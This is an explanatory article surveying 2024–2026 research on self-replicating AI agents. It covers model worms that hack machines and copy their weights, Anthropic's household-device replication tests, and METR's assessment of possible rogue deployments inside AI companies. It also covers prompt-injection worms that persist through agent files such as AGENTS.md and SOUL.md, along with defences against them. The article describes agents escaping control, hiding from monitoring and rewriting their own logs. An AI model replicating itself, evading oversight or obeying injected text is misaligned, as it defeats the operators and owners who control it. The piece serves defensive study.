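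Even the oldest model broke in every time. Over those nine months, models got better at moving about 119 gigabytes of weights and getting a large model running on an unfamiliar machine. The rise from 6% to 81% therefore mostly reflects better system administration. It provides very little evidence about whether newer models are better at breaking into systems, because the target was too easy to reveal a difference.

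Claude and GPT agents can't reach their own weights, which are on their developers' servers, so Palisade had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead. This is a reasonable test of skill, since the work is much the same whichever weights the agent moves, but it gives a misleading picture of how copies would multiply. The agent that starts up on the new machine is a Qwen agent, which has a 19% success rate on this application, compared with 81% for Opus 4.6. To produce copies as capable as itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to get its weights out of Anthropic, and the copies would probably need considerably more hardware too.

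The Qwen models did copy themselves. In most successful runs, they sent their weights directly from the first machine to the second. Sometimes an agent (most often Opus 4.6 with its borrowed weights) worked out by itself that Hugging Face had the same weights and downloaded them from there. An open-weight agent can therefore be copied without a fast connection between the two machines, or even without keeping the first machine running until the transfer is done.

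Palisade also tested whether a copy could make another copy. After a success, the researchers usually saved the target's state and started the next attack from it, against a different application. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. The weights don't degrade from copy to copy, so the lower rates probably have more to do with the new targets. With one attempt at each step, the chance of three successes in a row would be about one in a thousand, although an agent outside a test might be able to try more than once.

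In a separate demonstration, the researchers used no saved states. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada, and it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, exploiting a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers stopped it after the third copy. Each machine had an entry that pointed to the next target, so no agent had to look for one. A single successful chain doesn't establish a success rate, but it does show that an open-weight model can get through the last five of the six stages repeatedly when the targets are weak.

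The Decoder points out that the experiment measures whether agents can replicate, not whether they tend to. Palisade has also published a simulator that extrapolates from the measured rates to real-world spread, so all the weaknesses of the targets affect its results too.

### A week on a vulnerable network

Guan and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge, built a worm that had to choose its own targets, whereas Palisade's agents attacked one known machine at a time. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one agent on an isolated network and left it alone for seven days. The network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines that included Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices. Each machine had at least one planted flaw, such as outdated software, a default password or a bad configuration.

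On average, the worm gained administrator rights on 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and launched copies on 20.4 (62%). The paper's claim that it exploited 73.8% of the network seems to be a mistake, because 23.1 is 73.8% of the 31.3 flaws the worm identified but 70% of the 33 machines. The longest line of descent had seven generations and the average was 5.1. Because agents could rewrite their own code, and therefore their own logs, the researchers checked every machine directly before counting it.

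In individual attacks, the agents correctly identified the flaw in 82% of attempts but exploited it in only 44%, mostly because the model wrote faulty code. The worm made up for this by retrying. When one copy failed to get into a machine, another would come back later and try a different approach. Retrying works well on an unmonitored network, but on a monitored one each failed attack gives somebody another chance to notice.

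The model was an ordinary open-weight one from 2025 that fits on a single high-end AI chip. Guan and colleagues attribute much of the worm's success to the harness, which split the work into eight phases, showed the model only the information relevant to the current one, and made it abandon an approach after repeated failures. The harness also provided ready-made tools for packaging the worm's code, installing it and launching the copy, because the model kept making mistakes when it did these things unaided. With the tools, 88% of the machines the worm exploited ended up running a copy. That figure reflects the researchers' engineering at least as much as the model's ability, but this is not very reassuring, since a criminal could write such tools too.

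The Morris worm could not learn new methods. To test whether this worm could, the researchers added three machines with flaws made public in April and May 2026, after the model's training, and gave the agents access to public information about those flaws. The agents gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching a machine still protects it, but patching one flaw across the whole network would not stop this worm.

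The experiment tested less than the headline suggests, because new copies in the main runs did not include the model itself. The researchers had only 30 AI chips, so every agent in these runs used a model on a shared pool of chips. Each new copy consisted of code and files and sent its queries to that pool, much as a copy might call a model company's servers. A real worm would instead use models on hijacked machines, so no company could cut it off. In separate tests on machines with their own chips, installing the model worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

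A worm of this design would depend on the few machines that can run its model. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have suitable chips. If defenders cleaned those five and blocked traffic to any hijacked chips outside the network, the remaining copies could no longer plan anything. Guan and colleagues instead stress that the worm has no single point of failure, because copies switch to another chip when one becomes unavailable. Both points are true, and which matters more would depend on how many chips the worm had taken over before anyone noticed.

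The worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. That would have given defenders some time to respond, and the worm may have spread more slowly without the shared pool. One security expert told Live Science that a basic monitoring setup could flag some of its behaviour. Another called the claim that it could target almost any device "technically correct and emotionally misleading", because any device with vulnerable software has always been at risk from malicious code. The researchers deliberately did nothing to make the worm hard to detect, so a malicious version might be harder to spot. The paper was still under peer review when they released it, and they have withheld much of the design, so other groups can't easily repeat the result for now.

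### From test networks to real ones

The biggest difference between the worm experiment and a real network is probably the share of machines that are vulnerable. If one machine in twenty on a real network had a flaw that the worm could exploit, the 33 vulnerable machines would be scattered among 660. The agents would spend most of their time on the other 627 and make many more failed attempts that somebody could notice. A real network would also have parts that can't reach each other, while every machine in the experiment could reach every other.

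Few of the vulnerable machines would have the chips to run a copy's own weights. The worm got around this by having weak machines use a model running on stronger ones. In experiments with household devices, Anthropic has explored using much smaller models instead.

A determined attacker might also do better than these tests suggest. Palisade used general-purpose harnesses and did not train any model for the task. Guan and colleagues got strong results from a modest model by building a better harness, but nobody in these studies combined such a harness with one of the strongest models. Doing so would presumably reduce the faulty code that caused most of the worm's failed attacks. A better model wouldn't help with machines that have no exploitable flaw, or with the lack of AI chips on most machines.

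| Test | What the researchers gave the agent | What the agent had to find or work out | What a real network would add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, 2025 | Separate tasks and simulated services | A solution to each task, with up to ten attempts | The need to complete all the tasks in one sequence, with real identity checks |
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Its own files, enough hardware and permission to use the computer | How to start a second copy on the same computer | A separate machine, and a way to gain access to it |
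| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Its own files, a login and a container with an AI chip | How to transfer the files, which packages were missing and how to start everything | A login that the agent must obtain itself, and a slower connection |
| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, May 2026 | The target's name, one easy flaw, weights to copy and a target with AI chips | The flaw, the login details and a way to install and start the model | A search for machines with suitable chips, better-protected logins, firewalls and intrusion detection |
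| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | A first machine inside the network, installation tools, attack guidance and a shared pool of AI chips | Which machines to attack, what was wrong with each and how to exploit it | Mostly well-secured machines, separated network segments, active defenders and few AI chips |

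## Finding computing power, staying online and growing faster than removal

A copy that has answered its first query may be gone an hour later because the owner restarts the machine or a hosting company rejects the payment. To keep running, it needs enough memory to hold the model, a processor fast enough to get things done, electricity, and either money or access that someone else pays for. Copies also have to multiply faster than people remove them.

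### Memory, speed and electricity

A model's weights have to fit in memory while it runs. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight model, has 26 billion weights. Compressing them to 4 bits each, which is common but reduces accuracy somewhat, brings them to 13 gigabytes. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, which can get long when an agent runs for hours.

A cheap Android TV box with 4 gigabytes of memory can hold less than a third of those weights. A laptop with 48 gigabytes has plenty of room, and a server with eight AI chips of 80 gigabytes each could hold 49 copies.

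Speed is a separate constraint. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of about three-quarters of an English word. According to vLLM's *Google/gemma-4-26B-A4B-it*, a guide to running the model, Gemma uses only 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. That makes it much faster but doesn't save memory, since the next token may need different parameters. Nadia Sora, who writes a technology newsletter, reports 51 tokens per second on a 48-gigabyte MacBook Pro.

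Smaller models can run on much cheaper hardware. Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* reports that small Gemma 4 models process 133 tokens of input per second and generate 7.6 on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer about the size of a bank card. An agent could work at that speed, but a model this small probably isn't capable enough to replicate itself.

An agent can get around the memory limit by splitting a larger model across several devices. A language model is a stack of layers, and each device can hold a few of them and pass its results to the next. Every token has to go through all the devices in turn, so extra devices add memory but don't make a single answer faster. The chain also stops if any device drops out. If each of 15 devices is on 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are on at once only 46% of the time. Spare devices holding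 the same layers would help, but the agent would have to hijack more devices.

Electricity costs the copy nothing on a hijacked device. If a TV box draws five watts, 15 of them draw 75 watts in total, and no household is likely to notice its share of the bill. But people also unplug devices, which stops a copy whether or not they know it is there.

### Paying for a server or stealing one

A copy that rents a proper server avoids these problems but has to pay for it. If an AI chip rents for two dollars an hour, a copy running on one chip costs about $1,460 a month and has to earn twice that to support a second copy of the same size. This isn't a large sum by the standards of online fraud, and opening the rental account may be harder for a copy than earning the money.

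TechCrunch, as relayed by the Albanian news site Albeu, reports that renting a server usually requires a payment method and sometimes proof of identity, which makes it harder for an agent to get resources without human help. In RepliBench, the models handled cryptocurrency payments but failed every identity check. However, a copy needs to find only one company that rents servers without checking identity. It could also pay a person to open the account, in which case the barrier depends on how many people would do so without asking questions.

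Stolen access avoids both the payment and the identity check. The owner may not look at the bill until the end of the month, and a large company may not look closely even then. A thief can also steal keys to a hosted model, so the copy needs no AI chips of its own. Anthropic's Zhou and Freeman, quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, say slow replicators would be a "bellwether" for faster ones that can steal such keys effectively or breach better-defended machines.

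The worm that Guan and colleagues tested is designed to take its computing power from the machines it infects. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls it persistent and self-sufficient for that reason. But the main runs used the researchers' chips, so his description fits the worm's design better than those runs.

### Anthropic's experiments with household devices

Most hijackable devices are more like TV boxes than servers. An October 2026 study by Zhou and Freeman examined whether small models could run on such devices, testing several parts of the process separately.

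One part was getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, managed this on eight of nine types of machine, including Apple computers, a gaming PC and AI chips from Google and AMD.

Zhou and Freeman tested whether cheap devices could run a capable model by splitting Gemma 4 26B-A4B across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Each box held two of the model's layers, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) explains. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or a 300-word page in about 17 minutes. The MacBook in Sora's newsletter is roughly 130 times as fast.

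The replication test used eight virtual Android devices in Google's cloud. The researchers started an agent on one and left a debugging connection open on the others with no password. The agent had to reach each device, transfer the files and start a model there. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself, however. It ran on a separate server because the virtual devices were far too small for it, and it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. Turning off that server would have stopped the spread. Palisade's Claude agents had the same limitation when they installed Qwen's weights instead of their own.

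No small model completed the whole cycle. According to Tom's Hardware, every other open-weight model in the test failed unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The small models could ask a larger model for help but didn't use it well. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, also says that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the steps but struggled to complete the full sequence.

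The study also tested whether copies could benefit from their predecessors' experience. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that instances of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by earlier instances, and that their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Those percentages can't refer to the whole cycle, since no small model completed it, but they are direct evidence that copies can benefit from what earlier copies learned, as the selection argument assumes. Notes about one kind of device would probably help less on another.

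### How close are small models?

Zhou and Freeman describe the gap as one between a floor, the smallest model that can reliably replicate, and a ceiling, the largest model that the target devices can run. Replication on household devices becomes possible when the floor drops below the ceiling. In the open-weight tests, the floor was GLM-5.2, which is about 25 times as large as a 30-billion-parameter model. Even at 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 would take up 372 gigabytes and need more than 400 TV boxes at the load each one carried in the experiment.

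They project that a model with about 30 billion parameters could be capable enough by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their historical rate. They measured that rate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of general ability. Success at replication tracked general ability fairly well in the Fudan experiments, so the index is reasonable for a rough guess. It is much less reliable for predicting a particular quarter, because an agent can score well on general tests and still fail halfway through a long job. The forecast also covers only the minimum capability needed, and a model that can finish the job in principle might still take so long that somebody unplugs the device first.

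Anthropic estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that on the TV boxes Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to get a model running on a new host, and Gemma would take 71 to 150 hours. Conventional malware can do its work within seconds of arriving. At the MacBook's 51 tokens per second, generating as many tokens as Gemma could in 71 to 150 hours on the boxes would take about 33 to 69 minutes. The long set-up times therefore come almost entirely from the hardware, and a replicator that reached some ordinary computers could be far faster.

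A replicator could also run mostly on ordinary code and use a model only when something unexpected happened. Tom's Hardware suggests that such a hybrid would get some of the benefits of a model without running one on every device. A criminal seems more likely to choose this design than a worm that uses a model for every step at 0.39 tokens per second.

Critics have mostly objected to how Anthropic presented the work. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, wrote that the company had run a very slow model on cheap TV boxes and separately tested replication on a simulated network with deliberately open connections, while the capable model ran on other servers. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) quotes him calling this interesting engineering but not yet evidence of worms spreading on their own in the real world. He is right about the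 experiments, and Zhou and Freeman concede much of this, calling their result an upper bound on real-world success because breaking in was trivial.

Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity chief, told Reuters that running a model on cheap televisions is not in itself a major threat. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate*, which also relays Martin's comments. Li said that a worm-like model could find its own ways into devices and would be much harder to stop if it ran on many of them without relying on a central service. Both can be right, because Martin was judging what Anthropic demonstrated and Li was describing what a complete replicator could do. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*,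 considers the threat less novel than it seems.

Another objection is that the data transfers would be noticed. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, has pointed out that transferring a model's weights would be conspicuous, and Tom's Hardware expects the traffic between devices that share a model to expose them too. This objection is strong for a monitored company network but weaker for a home, where Gemma's 13 gigabytes are comparable to a few films. Once the model is running, each box sends only a few thousand numbers per token to the next one, which at 0.39 tokens per second is less traffic than a video call.

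### What two million TV boxes could do

Kimwolf, a botnet consisting mainly of Android TV boxes, infected more than two million devices at its peak. Anthropic calculated that a fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, with each group of 15 devices running one copy. Their combined output would equal that of roughly 40 Nvidia H100s, a type of AI chip common in data centres. Renting the same capacity would cost $1,920 a day at two dollars per chip-hour. A replicator with two million devices and any way of making money from them would do better to rent chips.

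Tom's Hardware finds the figure unintimidating, which is fair if it is taken as a measure of intelligence. Each copy would still generate only 0.39 tokens per second, and 133,000 slow agents can't easily be combined into one fast one. But much of the harm botnets do doesn't require intelligence. Two million devices can flood a website with traffic whether or not they run a model, and the copies could use their few tokens to keep the devices infected.

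Tom's Hardware also calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 agent-years, even at 28 hours each, but most of those agents would be working at the same time. If every infected device could infect another in 28 hours, the population would pass two million after 21 doublings, or less than 25 days. The main obstacles are that small models can't yet do this and that people would be removing copies the whole time.

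### Hardware already in place at AI companies

An agent inside an AI company's data centre is surrounded by servers already set up to run large models, so it doesn't need stolen TV boxes. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised self-replication may be more feasible there, according to Albeu. The agent wouldn't have to pay for anything or prove its identity, and it would have access to the most capable models, which outsiders can't download.

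The numbers support his view. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an agent would need 40 of them (0.04%) to match the computing power of the whole Kimwolf-sized fleet. Buggy software jobs can easily waste more than that.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is the most detailed outside assessment of this possibility. It covers the pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed a month ending on 16 March. METR had access to the companies' internal models and to unpublished information, including how staff used the models. It studied what the models could do, how they behaved and how closely the companies monitored them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

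METR judged what agents could plausibly have done, and did not report finding a rogue deployment that had grown large. Its assessment describes the models and monitoring of early 2026, and both have changed since. Still, the assessment is more directly relevant to the most capable systems than any test on TV boxes, because it concerns real companies and their monitoring.

The company can still stop every copy once its staff notice the rogue deployment, and growth makes them more likely to notice. A deployment that doubled daily would grow from one copy to more than 16,000 in two weeks, and someone would notice the missing chips. To last, a rogue deployment would have to stay small or move some copies elsewhere.

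### Growth against removal

Suppose that each copy makes new copies at an average rate *b*, and that people remove each copy at an average rate *d*. If the population is *N*, it grows by *bN* and shrinks by *dN* per unit of time. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the population after time *t* is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ e^((*b* − *d*)*t*).

If each copy makes new copies at rate *b* and is removed at rate *d*, it lasts 1/*d* on average and leaves an average of *b*/*d* successors. This ratio is the reproduction number that epidemiologists use for infections. The population grows if the ratio is above 1, with a doubling time of ln 2/(*b* − *d*), and dies out if it is below 1.

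If each copy makes one new copy every 24 hours and lasts 48 hours on average, the reproduction number is 2 and the population doubles about every 33 hours. If defenders reduce the average lifetime to 20 hours, the reproduction number falls to 0.83 and the population halves about every three and a half days. Defenders can eliminate the population without finding every copy at once, as long as they keep the average lifetime below 24 hours.

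When the reproduction number is near 1, a modest improvement in the agents can determine whether they die out or spread. Agents that make one attempt a day and last 48 hours would have a reproduction number of 0.9 at Qwen3.5-9B's first-generation success rate of 45%, so they would die out. At its fifth-generation rate of 84%, the number would be 1.68 and they would spread. Anthropic didn't measure success at complete replication, so these numbers only illustrate how much inherited notes could matter.

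Mirai, a botnet that infected home routers and security cameras from 2016, provides some evidence of how quickly people remove infections from household devices. According to NDTV, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined and notified infected customers, compared with 74% when nobody notified them. If removal happened at a constant rate, infections lasted an average of about 133 hours with notification and 249 hours without.

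Combining the faster clean-up with Anthropic's set-up times gives a rough idea of how small-model replicators would do:

| Model and time per new copy | Average lifetime | Reproduction number | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 28 hours | 133 hours | 4.8 | Doubles about every 25 hours |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 51 hours | 133 hours | 2.6 | Doubles about every 2.4 days |
| Gemma 4 26B, 71 hours | 133 hours | 1.9 | Doubles about every 4.4 days |
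| Gemma 4 26B, 150 hours | 133 hours | 0.9 | Halves about every 34 days |

The growing cases roughly match the "doubling time of days" that Zhou and Freeman expect. They assume that every attempt succeeds, that finding and entering a device takes no time, and that there is always another vulnerable device. No small model can yet complete the cycle, so *b* is currently zero for these models. If they could, and nothing else changed, a clean-up as good as the one against Mirai would stop only the slowest of the four in the table.

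The table also treats each copy as a single device, which greatly overstates how long a copy of Gemma would last. Splitting the model over 15 boxes makes cheap hardware usable, but the copy stops when the first box is cleaned. If each box lasts 133 hours on average, that happens after about nine hours. Without spare boxes or a quick way to replace lost ones, the reproduction number is then about 0.12, even at the faster set-up time.

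On the other hand, Mirai may have been unusually easy to remove. It existed only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it until the device was infected again. A replicator that saved itself to storage could survive a restart.

Luck matters a great deal while the population is small. In this model, a single copy with a reproduction number of 2 still has a 50% chance of dying out, because somebody may remove the first few copies before they reproduce. If the population starts with ten copies, that chance falls to about one in a thousand. Removing copies in the first days is therefore far more effective than removing the same number later.

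Growth also slows as vulnerable machines run out. If cleaned machines remain vulnerable, a population with a reproduction number of 2 levels off when it occupies about half of the vulnerable machines. New infections then only replace the copies that people remove. If owners fix the flaw while cleaning, the number of vulnerable machines keeps falling and the population eventually dies out. The mathematical biologist alexwasburne notes in *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI* that the mathematics of competition is the same in ecology and in economic systems. On household devices, self-replicating AI would compete with existing botnets, among others.

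The model's least realistic assumption is that rates stay constant. Removal could speed up once defenders learn to recognise the copies, or slow down once only the well-hidden ones remain.

### Palisade's 13,000 copies in 12 hours

Palisade Research built a public simulator that projects a growth curve from its laboratory results. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies within 12 hours in the simulation. Growing from one copy to 13,000 takes 13.7 doublings, so the population doubled about every 53 minutes. If nobody removes any copies, that means each agent makes a new copy every 76 minutes on average. To stop the spread, defenders would have to cut the average lifetime of a copy to less than 76 minutes, and any process that waits for a person to read an email would be too slow.

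Palisade's researchers call the result an upper limit. The simulator's success rates and replication times come from tests on weakly defended machines, where the agents already knew which machine to attack. The simulator also assumes an unlimited supply of targets. If the same growth continued for another 12 hours, there would be 169 million copies, each needing a machine with enough AI chips to run a large model. The world has far fewer such machines, and fewer still that are badly protected.

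The number of copies depends heavily on how long each agent takes to find a target. If each agent spent an extra six hours looking for a suitable machine, there would be about five copies after 12 hours instead of 13,000.

The choice of model matters almost as much, because the copies that Opus installed in the laboratory were less capable Qwen models. If every agent in the simulation succeeded at Qwen's rate of 19% instead of Opus's 81%, and took the same time per attempt, they would produce about nine copies in 12 hours.

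## Spreading through messages and files without copying a model

An agent worm consists only of text, and the agents it reaches are already running, so its spread isn't limited by the memory and set-up time that a copy of a model needs.

### Why reading can change what an agent does

A language model receives everything as one sequence of text: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, web pages and emails. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to trust some parts more than others, but neither guarantees that a model will treat an email only as information. If an address field contains the words "cancel all payments", an agent that reads it might cancel them, while an ordinary invoicing program would just print the words.

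OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines a prompt injection as an attack in which a third party misleads a model by putting malicious instructions into its conversation. Suppose an email to the café chain's purchasing agent includes a line telling it to send all future orders to another supplier. If the agent complies, the attacker has changed its behaviour without using a password or a software flaw. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI has said some such attacks on AI browsers may never be fully solved.

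Many injections have no effect after the conversation ends. A worm's text has to make the agent store it, act on it again later and pass it on. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe what happens inside each infected agent as a sequence:

*W*(*f*) ≺ *R*(*f*) ≺ *A*

Here *W* is the writing of attacker-influenced text to a file *f*, *R* is the model's later reading of that file, *A* is a high-risk action such as sending a message, and ≺ means "happens before". Weeks can pass between the steps. The agent has permission for each step, so a permission system that checks one action at a time won't block any of them.

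The first demonstrations, both from 2024, lacked lasting storage. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, named after the 1988 worm, which spread between AI email assistants using a prompt that made the model reproduce it. According to Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, they tested it on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA. The assistants looked up old emails when writing new ones, and the spread ended once they stopped retrieving the email that contained the prompt. Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's "Prompt Infection" then showed malicious instructions passing directly from model to model within a multi-agent system, again without surviving into a new session.

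### AgentWorm

OpenClaw agents have lasting storage. At the start of each session, the harness loads text files from the agent's workspace, including SOUL.md, which describes its personality, and AGENTS.md, which contains its working rules. The agent can edit these files. Owners can also install "skills", packages of instructions and code from a public marketplace.

In *AgentWorm*, first published in March as *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a worm could use those files. They ran several OpenClaw agents on one computer, connected only by a simulated chat channel, and infected the first agent by hand. That agent then tried to get a second agent to add the worm's text to AGENTS.md by sharing a web link, recommending a skill or asking directly. The text included one of three harmful tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, or fetching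 further orders from the attacker's website.

The researchers ran 50 trials of every combination on each of five models, 2,250 in all. A trial succeeded only if the second agent stored the text, carried out the task after a restart and later included the text in its reply to a routine message. This happened in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. Skills worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct requests and 51% for web links, probably because an agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill it installs. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the 63% rate may not hold for agents that use those companies' models.

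The worm failed most often at the first stage, where the second agent did not store the text in 23% of trials. No agent removed the text once it was stored, and in a separate set of 90 trials, it always remained after five restarts. Repeated attempts also helped the worm get in, raising its success rate with Kimi-K2.5 from 22% on the first attempt to 40% after up to three.

Zhang and colleagues also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops between agents. The average chain length was 4.8 for skills, 4.1 for web links and 3.0 for direct requests. Skills and web pages stay the same however many agents use them, but each agent that passes on a direct request rewords it a little, so the instructions become vaguer. These tests appear to have used MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant of the models, so chains would probably be shorter with the others.

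Hermes Agent, an independently written framework, has the same weakness as OpenClaw. It scans new skills for dangerous commands and reads a skill's full text only when it needs that skill. The scanner blocked the original worm every time, but versions adapted to Hermes succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the same route and model on OpenClaw.

### Which defences stopped it

Zhang and colleagues first tried adding written rules to the agents' files. In tests on four of the models, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials without any rules, 55% with general advice to be careful, and 53% with a rule to treat outside content as data. A rule explicitly forbidding agents to change their own configuration files at a stranger's request lowered the rate to 37%. They found that agents often read the rule and the worm's text in the same file, gave them equal authority and followed whichever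 was more specific.

The second rule seemed to make skills more dangerous, with success rising from 65% to 75%. Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation, but each figure apparently comes from 20 trials, so the difference is two trials and could easily be chance.

They then tested controls that don't depend on the model's judgement:

| Share of trials in which the agent | No extra controls | Shell commands restricted | Sandbox |
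| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored the text | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Carried out the harmful task | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed the text on | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| Did all three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting shell commands produced carriers, which did no damage themselves but went on infecting others, so the bottom row alone makes the restriction look more successful than it was. The sandbox worked because it discarded any changes to AGENTS.md at the end of the session. It would also discard useful changes, which is a drawback for an agent that is supposed to learn its owner's preferences.

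A sandbox may not stop an agent that reads some text from forwarding it in the same session. AgentWorm's test didn't cover this because it measured spread in a later conversation. When Zha and Wang turned off file writing in one framework, their worm could no longer persist but could still propagate.

Few owners seem to use either control. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub. Three of them restricted commands, and none turned on the sandbox. This is weak evidence about OpenClaw users in general, since only 14 of the files they collected came from active deployments and careful owners may be less likely to publish theirs. Many of these people had thought about security, since 51 of the 82 files required a login, but a login does not stop a worm that arrives in a message the agent is supposed to read.

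### Between different frameworks

A May 2026 study by Zha and Wang tested whether a worm could cross from one kind of agent to another. They examined three open-source frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. An automated search of the source code found 31 places where text could persist and later return to the model. Task lists that the agent checks on a schedule were the most useful to an attacker, because they return the stored text to the model without anyone sending another message.

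In all three frameworks, one message started a chain that infected three agents with no further human action. Another three-agent chain crossed between frameworks through a shared messaging channel. In another test, an infected agent with few permissions influenced an agent that could run shell commands, and the second agent used its greater permissions to carry out the attacker's instructions.

The paper reports 100% compliance for both models it names, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it doesn't give the number of trials, so 100% could mean three out of three. The results therefore show that the attack is possible but give little evidence of how often it would work. Both models are also old and small by late 2026 standards.

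Zha and Wang's defence targets the sequence *W* ≺ *R* ≺ *A*, in which an untrusted write is followed by a read and then a high-risk action. The harness tracks which files contain untrusted text, and a model may not read such a file while it can take high-risk actions. For each file, the permitted sequences are *R*\**W*\*, meaning any number of reads followed by any number of writes, with no read after an untrusted write. If untrusted text arrives directly from outside, there is no earlier write to detect, so the harness lets the model read it but then blocks high-risk actions or requires approval for them.

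They prove that no worm can complete its cycle under these rules, because text that returns through a file fails at *R* and text from outside fails at *A*. The proof assumes that the harness controls every relevant read and action, never loses track of untrusted text, and treats everything the model writes after reading such text as untrusted too. These assumptions are hard to meet in software that people extend with skills from strangers.

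The defence blocked every attack the researchers tried on one of the frameworks. They report that ordinary work continued, but give no figures on how often the defence interfered with it. An agent that answers customers' emails reads untrusted text before almost every message it sends, so its owner might have to approve a great many replies.

### Text that persuades, and text that changes

AgentWorm's text was disguised as routine setup instructions, while *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that agents adopt and pass on through ordinary conversation. In one test, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a cause to promote, such as whale welfare or AI supremacy. Another model judged from each agent's memory file whether the agent had adopted the cause.

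Texts promoting harmless causes spread more easily than those promoting harmful ones. Texts promoting AI supremacy spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Even the successful texts spread poorly when the first agent could reach the rest of the team only through one other agent.

A second test passed text along a chain of agents modelled on OpenClaw. According to Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), 88% of attempts to pass on the text used SOUL.md, and 55% of these infected the next agent. Attempts that used ordinary workspace files succeeded about 17% of the time. GPT-5.4 had resisted AI supremacy in the coding test but was as vulnerable here as Haiku 4.5, so a model's resistance in one setting isn't a reliable guide to its resistance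 in another. Sonnet 4.6 found the text in its own SOUL.md, deleted it and warned the agent it was talking to.

The researchers also passed four texts, each demanding a concrete action, through 20 successive agents, deleting every file except SOUL.md at each step. All four survived, and some changed and became better at infecting new agents than the originals. This is some of the most direct evidence for the selection argument, because the text varied, agents inherited the variations, and some variations spread better. It doesn't show that such changes would continue for long or make the text more harmful.

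A single paragraph warning agents about mind viruses almost completely stopped the spread. The researchers tried more than 150 variants over 15 rounds to defeat the warning with Haiku 4.5, and none infected more than one agent in the chain. This result is hard to reconcile with AgentWorm's 37% success rate against the most specific written rule. AgentWorm was tested on different models, and its text often came with a skill that the agent had already agreed to install. A warning about persuasive ideas might do little against something that looks like an installation step. Testing both attacks on the same models with the same warning would help explain the difference.

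### Worms in ordinary office software

Similar weaknesses exist in mainstream products, not only in OpenClaw. Radware, a security company, found a flaw in ChatGPT's connections to email and other services that let attackers keep lasting access and spread the attack like a worm. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

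Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, built a worm that spreads through Microsoft's Copilot for Word. The worm consists of instructions in a document that human readers can't see. When somebody uses that document as source material for a new one, Copilot follows the instructions and copies them into the new document. In his demonstration, Copilot also halved the financial figures in a report. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that Måløy told Microsoft about the problem in March 2026 and got past two attempted fixes, the second within a day. Joos (2026) notes in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that he published his findings in July with no fix in place.

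The Word worm needs a person to start each new document, so it spreads only as fast as people create them. But a company can't stop it by deleting the original file, because every infected document can infect others.

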